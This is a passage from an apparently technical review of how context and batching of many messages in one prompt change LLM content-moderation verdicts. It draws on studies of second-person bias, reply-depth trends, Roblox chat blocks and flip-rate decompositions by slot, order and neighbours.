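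The uneven correction rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Judging from the figures, about 85% of the errors were false positives. A model that became more lenient with any longer prompt would correct many of these and few false negatives, whether or not the content of the conversation affected its verdicts. The researchers also changed the wording of the prompt when they added the parent. Some of the supposed errors may also have been correct verdicts, since the researchers agreed with the model on 48% of its false positives in one news community that they examined closely.

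In the test of newer models by Suvarna and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with raters from the group a post was about on 69.7% of the full test set and on 65.2% of the posts that came with a conversation. All nine general models and safety classifiers for which they give both figures did worse on the posts with conversations. But these were different posts from the ones without conversations, and perhaps harder, so the gap does not measure the effect of adding context to the same post.

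### How models read replies

Yue and Vance offer the best evidence so far, because they had the same models judge the same replies with and without the parent comment. Their main collection holds 1.25 million comments from 271,000 reply threads on news sites. Crowd raters had labelled each comment without seeing its parent. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, answered the raters' question about every comment, and six other models answered it for all or part of the collection.

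When Haiku judged comments alone, it flagged 22% of them, while the crowd flagged 7.6%. Its extra flags were more common on comments that used "you" or a related word such as "your". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no such word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but passed the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

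To check whether comments full of "you" were ruder in a way the raters had overlooked, Yue and Vance kept only the comments that no rater had called toxic or marked as an insult or other offence. Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8% to 43% with the number of second-person words. Yue and Vance also changed only the pronouns in clearly harmless replies from deeper in the threads, and the flag rate fell from 28% to 20%. The word "you" itself therefore causes many of the flags, though not all.

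People mostly write "you" when they are answering someone. Among harmless comments, 23% of those at the start of a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A moderator that over-flags "you" will therefore over-flag deep replies, making threads seem to grow more toxic as they continue. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

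Yue and Vance prove a formula for such distortions. Write L(Z) for the slope of toxicity on reply depth under the crowd's labels and L(Y) for the slope under the moderator's verdicts. TPR is the share of toxic comments that the moderator flags, and FPR is the share of harmless ones. Then

L(Y) − L(Z) = (TPR − FPR − 1) × L(Z) + S_FP + S_TP,

where S_FP measures how far the false flags follow depth and S_TP does the same for the correct flags. If a moderator's errors have nothing to do with depth, both of these terms are zero on average and its slope is L(Z) multiplied by TPR − FPR. For any moderator better than chance, that is a weaker version of the true slope. Careless errors can hide a trend, but they cannot invent one.

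If a moderator's errors vary with depth, even a small change in its error rate can create a false trend in toxicity. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every level and that a moderator catches 80% of these. It also flags 5% of harmless comments at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level down. Because harmless comments are 90% of the total, the overall flag rate rises by 0.9 points per level, although toxicity stays constant. For Haiku, S_FP accounts for 90% of the gap between its slope and the crowd's.

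Showing the parent comment made the false rise worse for Haiku and Qwen, even though the parent supplies an innocent reason for the "you" in a reply. Among replies, Haiku's slope exceeded the crowd's by 1.29 points per level without the parent and by 1.59 with it. Relabelling a sample under unchanged conditions moved Haiku's slope by only 0.02. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the excess barely changed, from 1.41 to 1.42. Qwen, an open model, had almost no false rise when it judged comments alone but developed one when it saw the parent.

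The crowd had not seen the parents, so its labels may be the wrong standard for a model that had. Yue and Vance also repeated the comparison on about 9,900 replies that Xenos and colleagues had shown to raters together with the parent. Toxicity fell by 0.13 points per level in those raters' labels but rose by 1.92 in Haiku's, with the same parent in view.

The word "you" explains less of the false rise when Haiku is also shown the parent comment. When Haiku judged comments alone, putting every "you" into the third person removed two thirds of the rise. With the parent shown, Yue and Vance edited both comments in pairs where at least one addressed someone, and this removed only a quarter. After the edits, in pairs where both comments had originally addressed someone, Haiku still flagged 30% of harmless replies at the first level and 41% at the fifth or deeper. It was responding to something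 else in the exchange, possibly just the fact that two people were arguing.

Ana's "You're dead tomorrow" has both features, since it uses a second-person word and is part of an exchange. Ben's boast about his team gives a moderator the context it needs to allow her message. But it also turns the prompt into a quarrel, which may count against her with a model like Haiku.

Some of the problem comes from how readily the models flag comments. Yue and Vance had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 instead, and counted only as many of the top-rated ones as the crowd had called toxic. This cut the false rise for comments judged alone to about a third of its size. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the false rise by 0.26 points per level, and letting it reason at length first increased it by 0.83. Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" on Reddit, on the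 social network Gab and on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party.

### Toxic replies to toxic comments

Adding context also changed the measured spread of toxicity from comments to their replies in opposite directions for people and models. Yue and Vance measure this spread with a risk ratio, the toxic share of replies to toxic comments divided by the toxic share of replies to other comments. A ratio of 2 means that replies to toxic comments are twice as likely to be toxic. The table gives the ratios for the replies that raters judged both alone and in context.

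| Judge | Without the parent | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 | 0.98 |

With the parent in view, Qwen's labels show no spread at all.

The rise among people may not be entirely due to context. The ratio is also higher under a stricter standard for calling a comment toxic, even when no one sees the parent. On the full collection, the crowd's ratio is 1.96 when 30% of the votes are enough to call a comment toxic and 3.72 when 80% are needed. The raters who saw the parent called very few replies toxic, so they may have applied a stricter standard. Strictness is less likely to explain the models' fall, because Yue and Vance set Gemma and Qwen to flag as many comments as the crowd did, which holds the models' overall strictness roughly constant.

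A contrast effect explains part of the fall. With the parent in the prompt, Haiku caught 73% of toxic replies to civil comments but 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones. For Qwen, the rates were 27% and 17%. Without the parent, Haiku showed no such gap. These models apparently treat an insult as milder when it answers another insult. A platform might want to be lenient with people who retaliate, but that is a policy decision, and the prompt contained no instruction to be lenient.

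### Labelling a message or a conversation

Some harm appears only across several messages. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* explains that grooming develops slowly. The groomer builds trust, and later asks for personal details, suggests moving to another platform or proposes to meet. Each of these messages may be innocent in a chat between classmates.

Researchers recorded about 2 million messages by 105,000 users in four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Roblox's own filter had already masked parts of 4.3% of the messages. The researchers split the filtered chat, masked words included, into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines and used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to look for unsafe blocks. It flagged 7,254, or 19%. When the researchers read flagged blocks themselves, they found grooming, sexual content, harassment and threats that the filter had left visible.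 They concluded that the filter catches isolated explicit terms but misses harm that emerges over a conversation. The filter and the model differ in much more than how much text they process, so the study does not isolate the effect of context, but it does show that such harm exists in the chat.

The drawback of judging blocks is that a flag doesn't identify which messages are harmful. The 7,254 flagged blocks contain about 360,000 lines, and someone still has to find the harmful ones. A single block can also include many people, since one of the games puts up to 48 players on a server. Schurger-Foy and colleagues make the same objection to classifiers that read a whole match, which can detect that the match was toxic but not which messages made it so.

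Block-level rates are also easy to misread. If a share p of messages is harmful and these are scattered at random, the share of 50-message blocks containing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. When p is 0.4%, that is 18%. By the same formula, a moderator that wrongly flags only one message in 250 will wrongly flag 18% of harmless blocks if a single flagged message is enough to flag a block. Harmful messages tend to cluster in practice, which lowers the number of affected blocks, but flag rates for blocks and messages are still not directly comparable.

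Fixed blocks can also split the exchange that matters, so that the moderator sees two parts that may each look harmless. An exchange that spans k consecutive lines crosses a boundary with probability (k − 1)/50. This is 14% for eight lines, and 50% if other players' chatter stretches the same exchange over 26 lines.

The opposite mistake is to assign a conversation's label to one message. When a human moderator on Twitch bans someone, the record ties the ban to that user's last message, and Moon and colleagues treated that message as the one to explain. Their annotators could find no violation in 334 of these messages, even with the chat and the video. In some of these cases the offence may have come more than two minutes earlier, in which case a classifier trained on the record would learn to flag a harmless remark.

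Schurger-Foy and colleagues avoid both problems by asking whether the message about to appear is toxic, given everything before it. The verdict applies to one message by one person, and the earlier messages are only evidence. This works well when a particular message completes the harm, such as one containing the last digit of a phone number, but less well for grooming, where the platform has to decide how far a conversation may go before the next friendly question counts as a violation.

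Platforms must also decide how far back a moderator may look for evidence. Schurger-Foy and colleagues scored Call of Duty players by how often a classifier had flagged their messages in other matches during the same week. Predicting whether a new message was toxic from its sender's score alone gave a balanced accuracy of up to 74%, compared with 75% for their best classifier that used the message text. A moderator with access to such a history could score well while punishing people for their reputation. The same joke could pass or fail depending on what its sender had written to somebody else earlier that week.

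## Many messages judged in one prompt

In-context batching can put Ana's message in the same prompt as a stranger's question about bread flour. Unlike Ben's boast, that question doesn't help to explain what Ana meant by "dead". If a moderator flags a comment in one list of strangers' messages and passes it in another, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Xie and Alanwar ran the most detailed test so far of how often verdicts change like this.

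### The main experiment

The study used 2,000 English comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, each 20 to 300 characters long. Models rated the harm in every comment from 0 to 4. Level 0 covers ordinary chat and criticism that attacks no one, level 2 covers insults or harassment aimed at a person, and level 4 covers credible threats and encouragement of self-harm. A rating of 2 or more counted as a flag.

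Each model judged every comment both alone and in lists of 25. The comments were randomly divided into lists three times, so each comment had three different sets of neighbours and usually three different positions. All models used greedy decoding, which rules out chance in the choice of tokens. The full experiment used five freely downloadable models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and the core of it was repeated with four models of 14 to 32 billion.

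Each flip rate is compared with the largest flip rate caused by changes that should not matter, such as renaming the message labels. Under the same conditions, the models also graded short answers to science questions as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and predicted how many stars a customer had given a business from the text of the review.

In one example of a flip, a student answered a question about how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance, correctly writing that the optimum lies within the range. Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, marked this answer as correct with a probability of 0.97 when it judged the answer alone. In two random lists it marked the same answer as partially correct, with probabilities of 1.00 (rounded) and 0.85, and in a third it marked it as correct. Renaming the labels did not change the judgment, either alone or in the first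 list. The judgment depended on the list even though the model gave its chosen label a high probability every time.

### How many harm verdicts changed

The table gives the results for the 2,000 comments, as percentages of verdicts that differed.

| Model | Between two random lists | Largest baseline | Between alone and a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 14.0 |
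| Gemma-4 (small) | 13.0 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Granite | 15.7 | 5.9 | 19.5 |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 16.2 | 6.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 17.9 |

For the five smaller models, a new random list changed 13.0% to 16.2% of verdicts, which is 8.6 to 9.8 percentage points more than the largest baseline. For the four larger models, the difference was 5.8 to 9.1 points. A new list changes the neighbours, their order and usually the slot together, and the order and slot account for most of the effect.

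Larger models did not reliably change fewer verdicts. Gemma-4-31B changed fewer than the small Gemma, but Qwen3-32B changed nearly as many as Qwen3-8B. In an earlier study with another sample of comments, Xie and Alanwar compared three smaller Qwen models. Renaming the label of a comment judged alone changed 24.2% of verdicts for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% for the 4B model and 1.1% for the 8B model. Moving comments into lists changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8% for the same models. The effect of label names, which carry no information, nearly disappeared in the larger models, while the effect of other comments levelled off at about one verdict in eight.

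A model's confidence is only a partial guide to which verdicts will flip. Across the harm and grading tasks, when a smaller model was unsure of its verdict on an item judged alone, its verdict on that item flipped between lists 14% to 38% of the time. When it was sure, the verdict still flipped 6% to 21% of the time. A platform that rejudged only the unsure cases separately would therefore miss many of the flips. The share of unsure cases also varied, from 2.4% of items for one combination of model and task to 47.8% for another.

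The effect also occurs with text other than comments about harm. In short-answer grading, a new list changed 10.7% to 21.7% of the smaller models' decisions, even though the prompt did state that each answer stands on its own.

For star ratings, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed, against baselines of 1.3% to 2.2%. The excess was real but below the threshold Xie and Alanwar had set in advance, so they claim a general effect only for tasks with real ambiguity. The star-rating task was easy for the models, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two tasks.

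Even here, the written rating changed for 16% to 21% of reviews. The decision was only whether a review had four stars or more. About four fifths of the changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of that line, such as one star and two, so they did not affect the decision. On the harm scale, a new list changed the written level for 28% to 39% of comments, roughly twice as often as it changed the flag. A platform that acts on graded risk levels, by blocking one level and counting another towards a later review of the user, would be affected more than one that only flags or passes messages.

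### What a test of accuracy would have found

Qwen3-4B gave different verdicts on 13.7% of comments when it judged them in lists instead of alone. A platform could miss this change if it compared only overall accuracy and flag rates. The AUROC of the model's harm ratings against human labels was 0.781 for comments judged alone and 0.777 in lists, and the share of comments flagged rose from 58% to 60%. About 8 comments in every 100 must therefore have gained a flag, and about 6 must have lost one.

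The small Gemma model shows a different problem. When it judged comments in lists instead of alone, its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835, but the share of comments it flagged fell from 49% to 31%. If a model lowered all its ratings by the same amount, the ranking that AUROC measures would not change, but comments that had just reached level 2 would no longer be flagged. Gemma's verdict changed for 19.7% of comments. Given the 18-point fall in its flag rate, about 19 in every 100 comments must have lost a flag and about one must have gained one. Granite's flag rate also fell, from 59% to 43%.

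GLM-4 flagged 48% of comments whether it judged them alone or with others in one prompt. But about 8 in 100 comments lost a flag and about 8 in 100 gained one, so a dashboard that tracked only the flag rate would have shown no change. AUROC did fall here, from 0.805 to 0.772, the largest drop for any of the five smaller models on harm or grading.

These shifts varied across comments. In the earlier study, the small Gemma flagged 58% of comments about a racial group when it judged them alone and 35% in lists, while GLM-4 went from 49% to 55% on the same comments. Xie and Alanwar give these figures without margins of error, but with about 650 comments, a drop of 23 points is far too large to be chance. A platform that moved to lists to save money could become more lenient towards comments about race with one model and stricter with another, without changing its policy.

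Scoring against the human labels can also hide flips. The labels record whether a comment is hate speech, but the models' scale counts any insult aimed at a person as a flag, so a moderator that correctly flags an ordinary personal insult is marked wrong. Across harm and grading, the smaller models disagreed with the labels on 20% to 38% of items. With that many errors, a large number can be corrected while as many new ones appear on other items, leaving the total unchanged.

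### Savings and list length

Despite its drawbacks, judging many messages in one prompt saves tokens because the instructions aren't repeated for each message. In a typical case, *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024), the instructions took about 500 tokens and an average forum post about 50. At those lengths, judging one post per prompt takes 550 input tokens. A prompt with 50 posts takes 3,000, or 60 per post, which is 89% fewer.

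If the instructions take S tokens and each message takes L, a list of k messages uses S/k + L input tokens per message. With the same figures, a list of 5 uses 150 tokens per message and a list of 25 uses 70. A list of 5 therefore saves 73% compared with judging each message alone, while going from 25 to 50 adds just 2 percentage points to the saving. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) shows the same pattern in actual bills, including output, for a news-sorting task. The instructions made up about 60% of the total cost with one item per prompt and about 8% with 16.

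Decisions also change when the lists are short. Xie and Alanwar had the five smaller models judge harm and grade answers in lists of 5, 10, 25 and 50. With 5 items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made on the same items alone. With 50 items, 12% to 23% did. Shortening the lists is therefore a weak remedy, because a platform that goes from 50 messages per prompt to 5 pays two and a half times as much for input in this example and still gets most of the changed verdicts.

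Very long lists can also make the answer unusable. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four commercial models pick out relevant medical papers from a set of 790. GPT-5 failed completely with 400 papers per prompt. GPT-5 mini still returned a valid table with 400, but it found only 48% of the relevant papers, down from 88% with 200 per prompt.

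Short lists can fail too. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that, with 10 texts per prompt, a Gemma model gave unusable answers for 72% of the items in one political-science task. In a separate check of batching with OpenAI models, gpt-5.5 gave unusable answers for 68% of the items in another task. Batching typically made models running on the researcher's own machine only 1.2 to 1.9 times faster. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, however, almost every verdict was readable. A platform can retry a broken answer, but it may not notice the problem if the model lists only violations, as in Anthropic's sample code, because a message missing from a cut-off answer looks the same as one that passed.

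### The case for batching

Researchers who measured overall performance have mostly recommended the practice. *Batch Prompting* (2023) introduced it to save tokens and time, and found similar or better performance on ten datasets of reasoning and language tasks.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for judging many messages in one prompt, in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They had eight commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in lists of 1 to 1,000. Trained assistants had already labelled the same tweets. The models' tasks included deciding whether a tweet was relevant to the subject and which topic it covered. For six of the eight models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 percentage points of accuracy with one, while the token cost fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku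 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points in the longest lists.

Other items in the prompt can even help a model judge. Several of the models Pipal and colleagues tested became more accurate on the question about topics as the lists grew. They suggest that seeing many tweets together shows a model how the categories divide up the material. Fagerberg and colleagues found something similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worst when it saw one paper at a time, finding 85% of the relevant papers compared with 98% in lists of 200.

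In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, AUROC on harm was higher in lists for all four larger models, rising from 0.760 to 0.815 for Qwen3-32B. Most of this gain came from how the models used the scale rather than from better judgement. When they judged comments alone, they put 36% to 52% of them on level 3. A harmful and a harmless comment on the same level earn only half credit in AUROC, so this crowding lowered the score. In lists, the share on level 3 dropped to between 21% and 39%. Xie and Alanwar also calculated AUROC from the average level implied by the model's probabilities, which has no ties. For these models, the difference between lists and single comments then shrank to about 0.01 in either direction. The models could apparently rank the comments about equally well in both cases, but their written digits showed more of that ranking when they had other comments to compare. A platform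 that uses only the written digit would therefore still benefit from lists.

The verdict given alone can also be wrong. Xie and Alanwar had the five smaller models judge every item in fifteen random lists, and looked at the items where the majority of the fifteen verdicts disagreed with the verdict given alone. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label more often than the verdict given alone did, in one case for 83% of these items. They also adjusted the cutoff so that lists and single prompts produced equally many positive verdicts. The verdict given alone then differed from the majority of thirteen lists for 10.4% of items. A verdict from one more random list differed from such a majority about as often, for 11.0% of items.

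Judging messages alone does offer equal treatment. If two people post the same words, a moderator that sees only the policy and those words will treat them alike, apart from run-to-run noise, though it may be wrong about both. When it judges messages in a list, it may remove the first person's comment and keep the second's because of what strangers posted in the same minute, and neither person could find that out or appeal against it.

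### How both results can be true

Pipal and colleagues report that batching hardly matters, while Xie and Alanwar report that it changes one verdict in seven. The studies used different models and texts, which may explain part of the difference, but both results could hold even for the same model on the same messages, because accuracy stays the same when new errors replace an equal number of old ones. If a model makes a yes-or-no decision with 90% accuracy alone and 89% in lists, the share of verdicts that change could be anywhere from 1% to 21%. Pipal and colleagues used one shuffled order throughout and did not report how many individual labels changed, so their results cannot narrow that range.

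They also argue that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between the two people who labelled the tweets, which ran from 6% to 21% depending on the question. But the batching error is a net change in accuracy, while the disagreement counts every tweet the two people labelled differently. Two people can be equally accurate and still disagree about a fifth of the tweets, so subtracting their accuracy scores would not measure their disagreement. The fair comparison is between human disagreement and the flip rate. Xie and Alanwar's flip rates for harm, 13% to 16% for the smaller models, would fall in the middle of the human range. That can be read as reassuring, since platforms already accept that much disagreement between reviewers, or as a sign that which list a message is judged in matters about as much as which reviewer judges it.

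The right measure depends on how the verdicts will be used. A researcher estimating how many tweets discuss a subject can tolerate errors that cancel out. In moderation, wrongly restoring one person's comment does not help another person whose comment was wrongly removed.

But a shift in strictness matters even to a researcher who cares only about totals, as Matter and colleagues found early on. They used GPT-4 to measure violent language on a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, and tried several list lengths on 3,028 posts that two people had labelled. With 10 posts per prompt, the model classified 28% of posts as explicitly violent and another 14% as implicitly violent, through hints or coded language. With 200 posts per prompt, the figures were 16% and 2%. Changing only the number of posts per prompt had reduced the measured share of violent posts from 42% to 18%.

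Matter and colleagues used list length to adjust the model's sensitivity, and chose 50 posts per prompt because the resulting shares came closest to the human ones. This gets the totals about right but does not ensure that the model labels the right posts. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports the agreement between list lengths as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between GPT-4 with 10 posts per prompt and GPT-4 with 50, and 0.61 between GPT-4 with 50 posts and one of the two human raters. So GPT-4's labels differed about as much between the two list lengths as they did from a human rater's. Some of the difference between list lengths comes from the change in strictness itself.

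Document screening shows the same kind of shift in both directions. Hida and colleagues tested five literature reviews and found that judging papers in lists of 20 rather than alone changed 5.6% to 26.7% of a Llama model's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5 mini's. In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of the papers were relevant, Llama included more papers when it saw them in lists. In the other review, where 53% were relevant, it changed 80 of 300 decisions, and the published rates imply that 78 of those went from "include" to "exclude". Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a moderate share of each list. Because only one review had mostly relevant papers, they call this an observed pattern and not an established mechanism.

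### Limits of the evidence

The main experiment used English comments and one prompt template, with answers in JSON. When Xie and Alanwar reworded the instruction and repeated the comparison, new lists still changed 6.1% to 21.0% of decisions on harm and grading across all nine models, so the effect does not depend on one wording. Other answer formats could give different results.

None of the nine models is a frontier model. The closest evidence about commercial systems comes from the work in which Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect, using a closed model to judge Chinese comments. On two public collections, putting 16 comments in a request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of verdicts and lowered AUROC by 0.018 and 0.004. Rerunning the same lists changed 1.7% and 1.5% of verdicts. Hida and colleagues found effects of similar size for GPT-5 mini, but on a different task. Pipal and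 colleagues and Fagerberg and colleagues tested more capable models but measured only overall performance, so it remains unknown how many individual verdicts the strongest current models change.

The lists also differed from ordinary chat. The comments came from a collection built to study hate speech, and the models flagged roughly half of them when judging each one alone, so a typical list of 25 held about a dozen such comments. On most platforms, a list of that length would hold one or none. The flip rate could be lower there because fewer messages would be borderline. However, a harmful or ambiguous message would nearly always appear among harmless ones, which almost never happens in random lists from this collection.

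## Order, position and choice of neighbours

When a platform puts Ana's message in a new random list, it changes the strangers' messages in the prompt, their order, and usually the position of her own message. To learn which of these changes the verdict, a tester has to vary them separately as far as possible. They can't be fully separated, because new neighbours always come in a new order.

### Shuffling a list

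An order-invariance check shuffles a list of 25 messages that the moderator has already judged, has the moderator judge them again, and compares the two verdicts on each message. The software has to match verdicts by message, not position, because shuffling moves the messages. The policy and the texts are the same both times, so any flips beyond the noise floor come from the arrangement.

Shuffling a list changes both the target's position and the order of its neighbours, so the check can't show which change caused a flip. It also leaves the same messages in the list. Xie and Alanwar therefore made four different changes to the same 80 starting lists, each containing 25 of their 2,000 comments, assigned at random.

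| Change | Order of the neighbours | Target's slot | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the slot, reorder the others | New | Same | Same |
| Reorder the whole list | New | New | Same |
| Keep the slot, new neighbours | New | Same | New |
| New random list | New | New | New |

Xie and Alanwar gave every comment new neighbours without changing its position. They treated the 80 lists as the rows of a table with 25 columns, one for each slot, and shifted each column down by a different number of rows. Every comment stayed in its slot, but all 24 of its neighbours now came from other lists.

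Keeping a message in its slot while reordering the others is harder, because this can't be done for every message in a list at once. In each list, five comments stayed in slots 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, and the other 20 were shuffled. Only the five fixed comments count as targets. Four of each target's neighbours also stayed in place, so this condition slightly understates the effect of order.

These prompts also label comments by slot, so the first comment is always "c0". An apparent effect of position may therefore be partly an effect of the label.

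### Splitting the flip rate

Flip rates can be split into parts because they are variances in disguise. Count a flag as 1 and a pass as 0. If a moderator flags a target in a share p of all arrangements, the variance of its verdict is p(1 − p), exactly half the expected flip rate of 2p(1 − p) between two random arrangements. Variances from separate causes add up, so flip rates do too. Write O for the part due to the order of the neighbours, S for the slot, N for the choice of neighbours, and I for the interaction of slot and neighbours. Then the four flip rates are

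- keep the slot, reorder the others: O
- reorder the whole list: O + S + I
- keep the slot, new neighbours: O + N + I
- new random list: O + S + N + I

The interaction, I, covers effects that need a particular combination of slot and neighbours. For example, a group of violent threats might influence a target near the end of the list but not one at the start. Changing either the slot or the neighbours changes the combination, so I appears in three of the four lines.

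For Qwen3-8B on harm, the four flip rates were 9.3%, 12.8%, 13.0% and 14.9%. Subtraction gives the parts in percentage points:

- neighbours: 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1
- slot: 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9
- order: 9.3
- interaction: 14.9 − 9.3 − 2.1 − 1.9 = 1.6

By this count, the order of the neighbours accounts for 62% of the flips and the choice of neighbours for 14%. The difference 13.0 − 9.3 = 3.7 includes the interaction as well as the neighbours' part. The order part also includes some numerical noise. When Xie and Alanwar sent the same lists through the chip one at a time, 1.1% of this model's verdicts changed. That noise affects all four conditions equally, so it cancels out of the other three parts.

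"Order" is easy to misread here, so the table shows the flip rates, in percent, that three imaginary moderators would produce on a borderline target, with the real model's rates for comparison.

| Moderator | Reorder the others | Reorder the whole list | New neighbours, same slot | New random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the target only in slots 1 to 12 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Flags the five most aggressive messages in the list | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
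| Flags the target if the message just before it is hostile | 48 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B on harm | 9.3 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 |

(The second row assumes that the target is among the top five in 30% of lists. The third assumes that half of all messages are hostile, and leaves aside the first slot, where no message comes before the target.)

In the third row, every flip comes from what a neighbour wrote, but subtraction assigns 48 points to order and only 2 to the choice of neighbours. This is because almost any list of 24 unrelated messages contains both hostile and friendly ones, and the order determines which of them is next to the target. The neighbours' words can therefore matter even when order has a large share. If all 24 neighbours were identical, reordering them would change nothing. The neighbours' share measures only how much the target's chance of a flag, averaged over all orders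 and slots, depends on which messages are in the list.

### The first slot and the others

Verdicts in the first slot are much more stable than those in later slots. Xie and Alanwar held an item fixed in one slot and reordered the others. Across the five smaller models, on harm and on grading students' answers, this changed 4.0% of verdicts in the first slot and between 9.9% and 11.8% in the other four slots they tested. A model writing its first verdict has already read all 25 texts but has not yet given any other verdicts. In every later slot, a new order also changes the earlier verdicts. A stable verdict stays the same when its neighbours are reordered, but it may still be wrong or differ from the verdict on the same message alone.

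This difference distorts the order part of the calculation. One in five of the held targets was in the first slot, compared with one in 25 messages in an ordinary list of 25. Xie and Alanwar therefore reweighted the held targets, giving the first and last slots a weight of 1/25 each and the three middle ones 23/75 each. Across all five models and both tasks, this raised the flip rate from reordering the neighbours from 9.6% to 10.8%. Shuffling a whole list provides a check on the correction, because about one item in 25 stays in its old slot by chance. Among those items, 11.0% of verdicts changed, which is close to the corrected rate.

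For Qwen3-8B on harm, reweighting raises the order part from 9.3 to about 10.3 points and lowers the interaction from 1.6 to about 0.6. The slot and neighbour parts do not change, because the subtractions that produce them do not use the held targets.

Evidence from other tasks does not supply a simple rule about position, such as that early slots are stricter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a test in which models checked written work against a list of criteria, either one at a time or all in one prompt. With all the criteria together, a small Qwen model answered "true" more often at every position, and the increase was larger in the early and middle positions than near the end. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

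Frohmann and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3-4B gave the same documents higher relevance scores when they appeared earlier in a list. Changing the placeholder digit in the answer template weakened this effect, so part of it came from the template. When they placed documents in chosen slots and measured ranking quality, they found no consistent advantage for early slots in any of their 18 collections.

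### Why small shifts flip many verdicts

In Xie and Alanwar's model, each message has a hidden score, which is compared with a threshold to give the verdict. The neighbouring messages, their order and the message's own position shift this score slightly up or down. A shift can flip the verdict only if it is larger than the score's distance from the threshold, so doubling the size of the shifts flips about twice as many verdicts. Doubling their size also quadruples their variance, so the flip rate grows with the square root of the variance.

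The approximation √(2D)/π, where D is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the arrangement, is a simpler form of an exact result. When the threshold is at the median, so that the moderator flags half of all messages,

flip rate = arccos(1 − D)/π.

At D = 1%, a typical push is a tenth as large as the typical difference between messages, but 4.5% of verdicts flip. To lower the flip rate to 1%, a platform would have to reduce D to about 0.05%.

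Most platforms flag far fewer than half of their messages. If the threshold is h standard deviations from the average score, the flip rate is multiplied by roughly e^(−h²/2). For a moderator that flags 2% of messages, h ≈ 2.05 and the factor is 0.12, so with D = 1% only about 0.54% of verdicts flip. Half of these flips are flags that disappear. They amount to 0.27% of all messages, so about one flagged message in seven would have passed in another list.

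The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the arrangement shifts every message's score by amounts with the same spread. Xie and Alanwar tested it on patterns of verdicts that they had not used to fit it. Depending on the language model, 29% to 40% of the harmful and harmless comments did not get the same verdict in all six lists. Across the harm and grading tasks, the formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.4 percentage points.

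The model's predictions became less accurate with more lists. Across fifteen lists, the share of items with at least one dissenting verdict was 1.8 percentage points higher than predicted. The model also predicted slightly too many flips between majority votes. Both errors would arise if the arrangement affected some messages more than others, but the model assumes that it affects them all equally. D also depends on the threshold. For Qwen3-8B on harm, D is 12% when level 2 or above counts as a flag, but 26% when only level 3 or above does. If each comment had a single hidden score of the assumed kind, the two figures would be equal. The square-root relation is therefore a good guide to why flip rates are so high, but it is unreliable for predicting a platform's flip rate from a D measured at another threshold. The one-in-seven figure depends on the bell curve holding for rare, high scores,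 which the experiment did not test.

High confidence only partly protects a verdict from these effects. The smaller models' high-confidence verdicts still flipped 6% to 21% of the time on harm and grading, compared with 2.2% to 3.5% on the easier star ratings. The probability of a flag measures confidence under one exact prompt, and a different prompt can produce a confident verdict the other way. Because high-confidence verdicts are usually the majority, they can also account for most of the flips. For example, if 10% of messages get low-confidence verdicts that flip 30% of the time, and the rest flip 12% of the time, high-confidence verdicts account for 78% of all flips.

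The same mechanism explains why the five document scorers that Frohmann and colleagues compared had nearly equal ranking quality but selected different documents after a shuffle. Their quality measure depends only on the order of the ten highest-ranked documents, whereas a cutoff uses the scores themselves. A document just below the cutoff therefore needs only a slightly higher score to be selected, and the ranking may hardly change. The quality measure also hardly changes when two similar documents near the top swap places.

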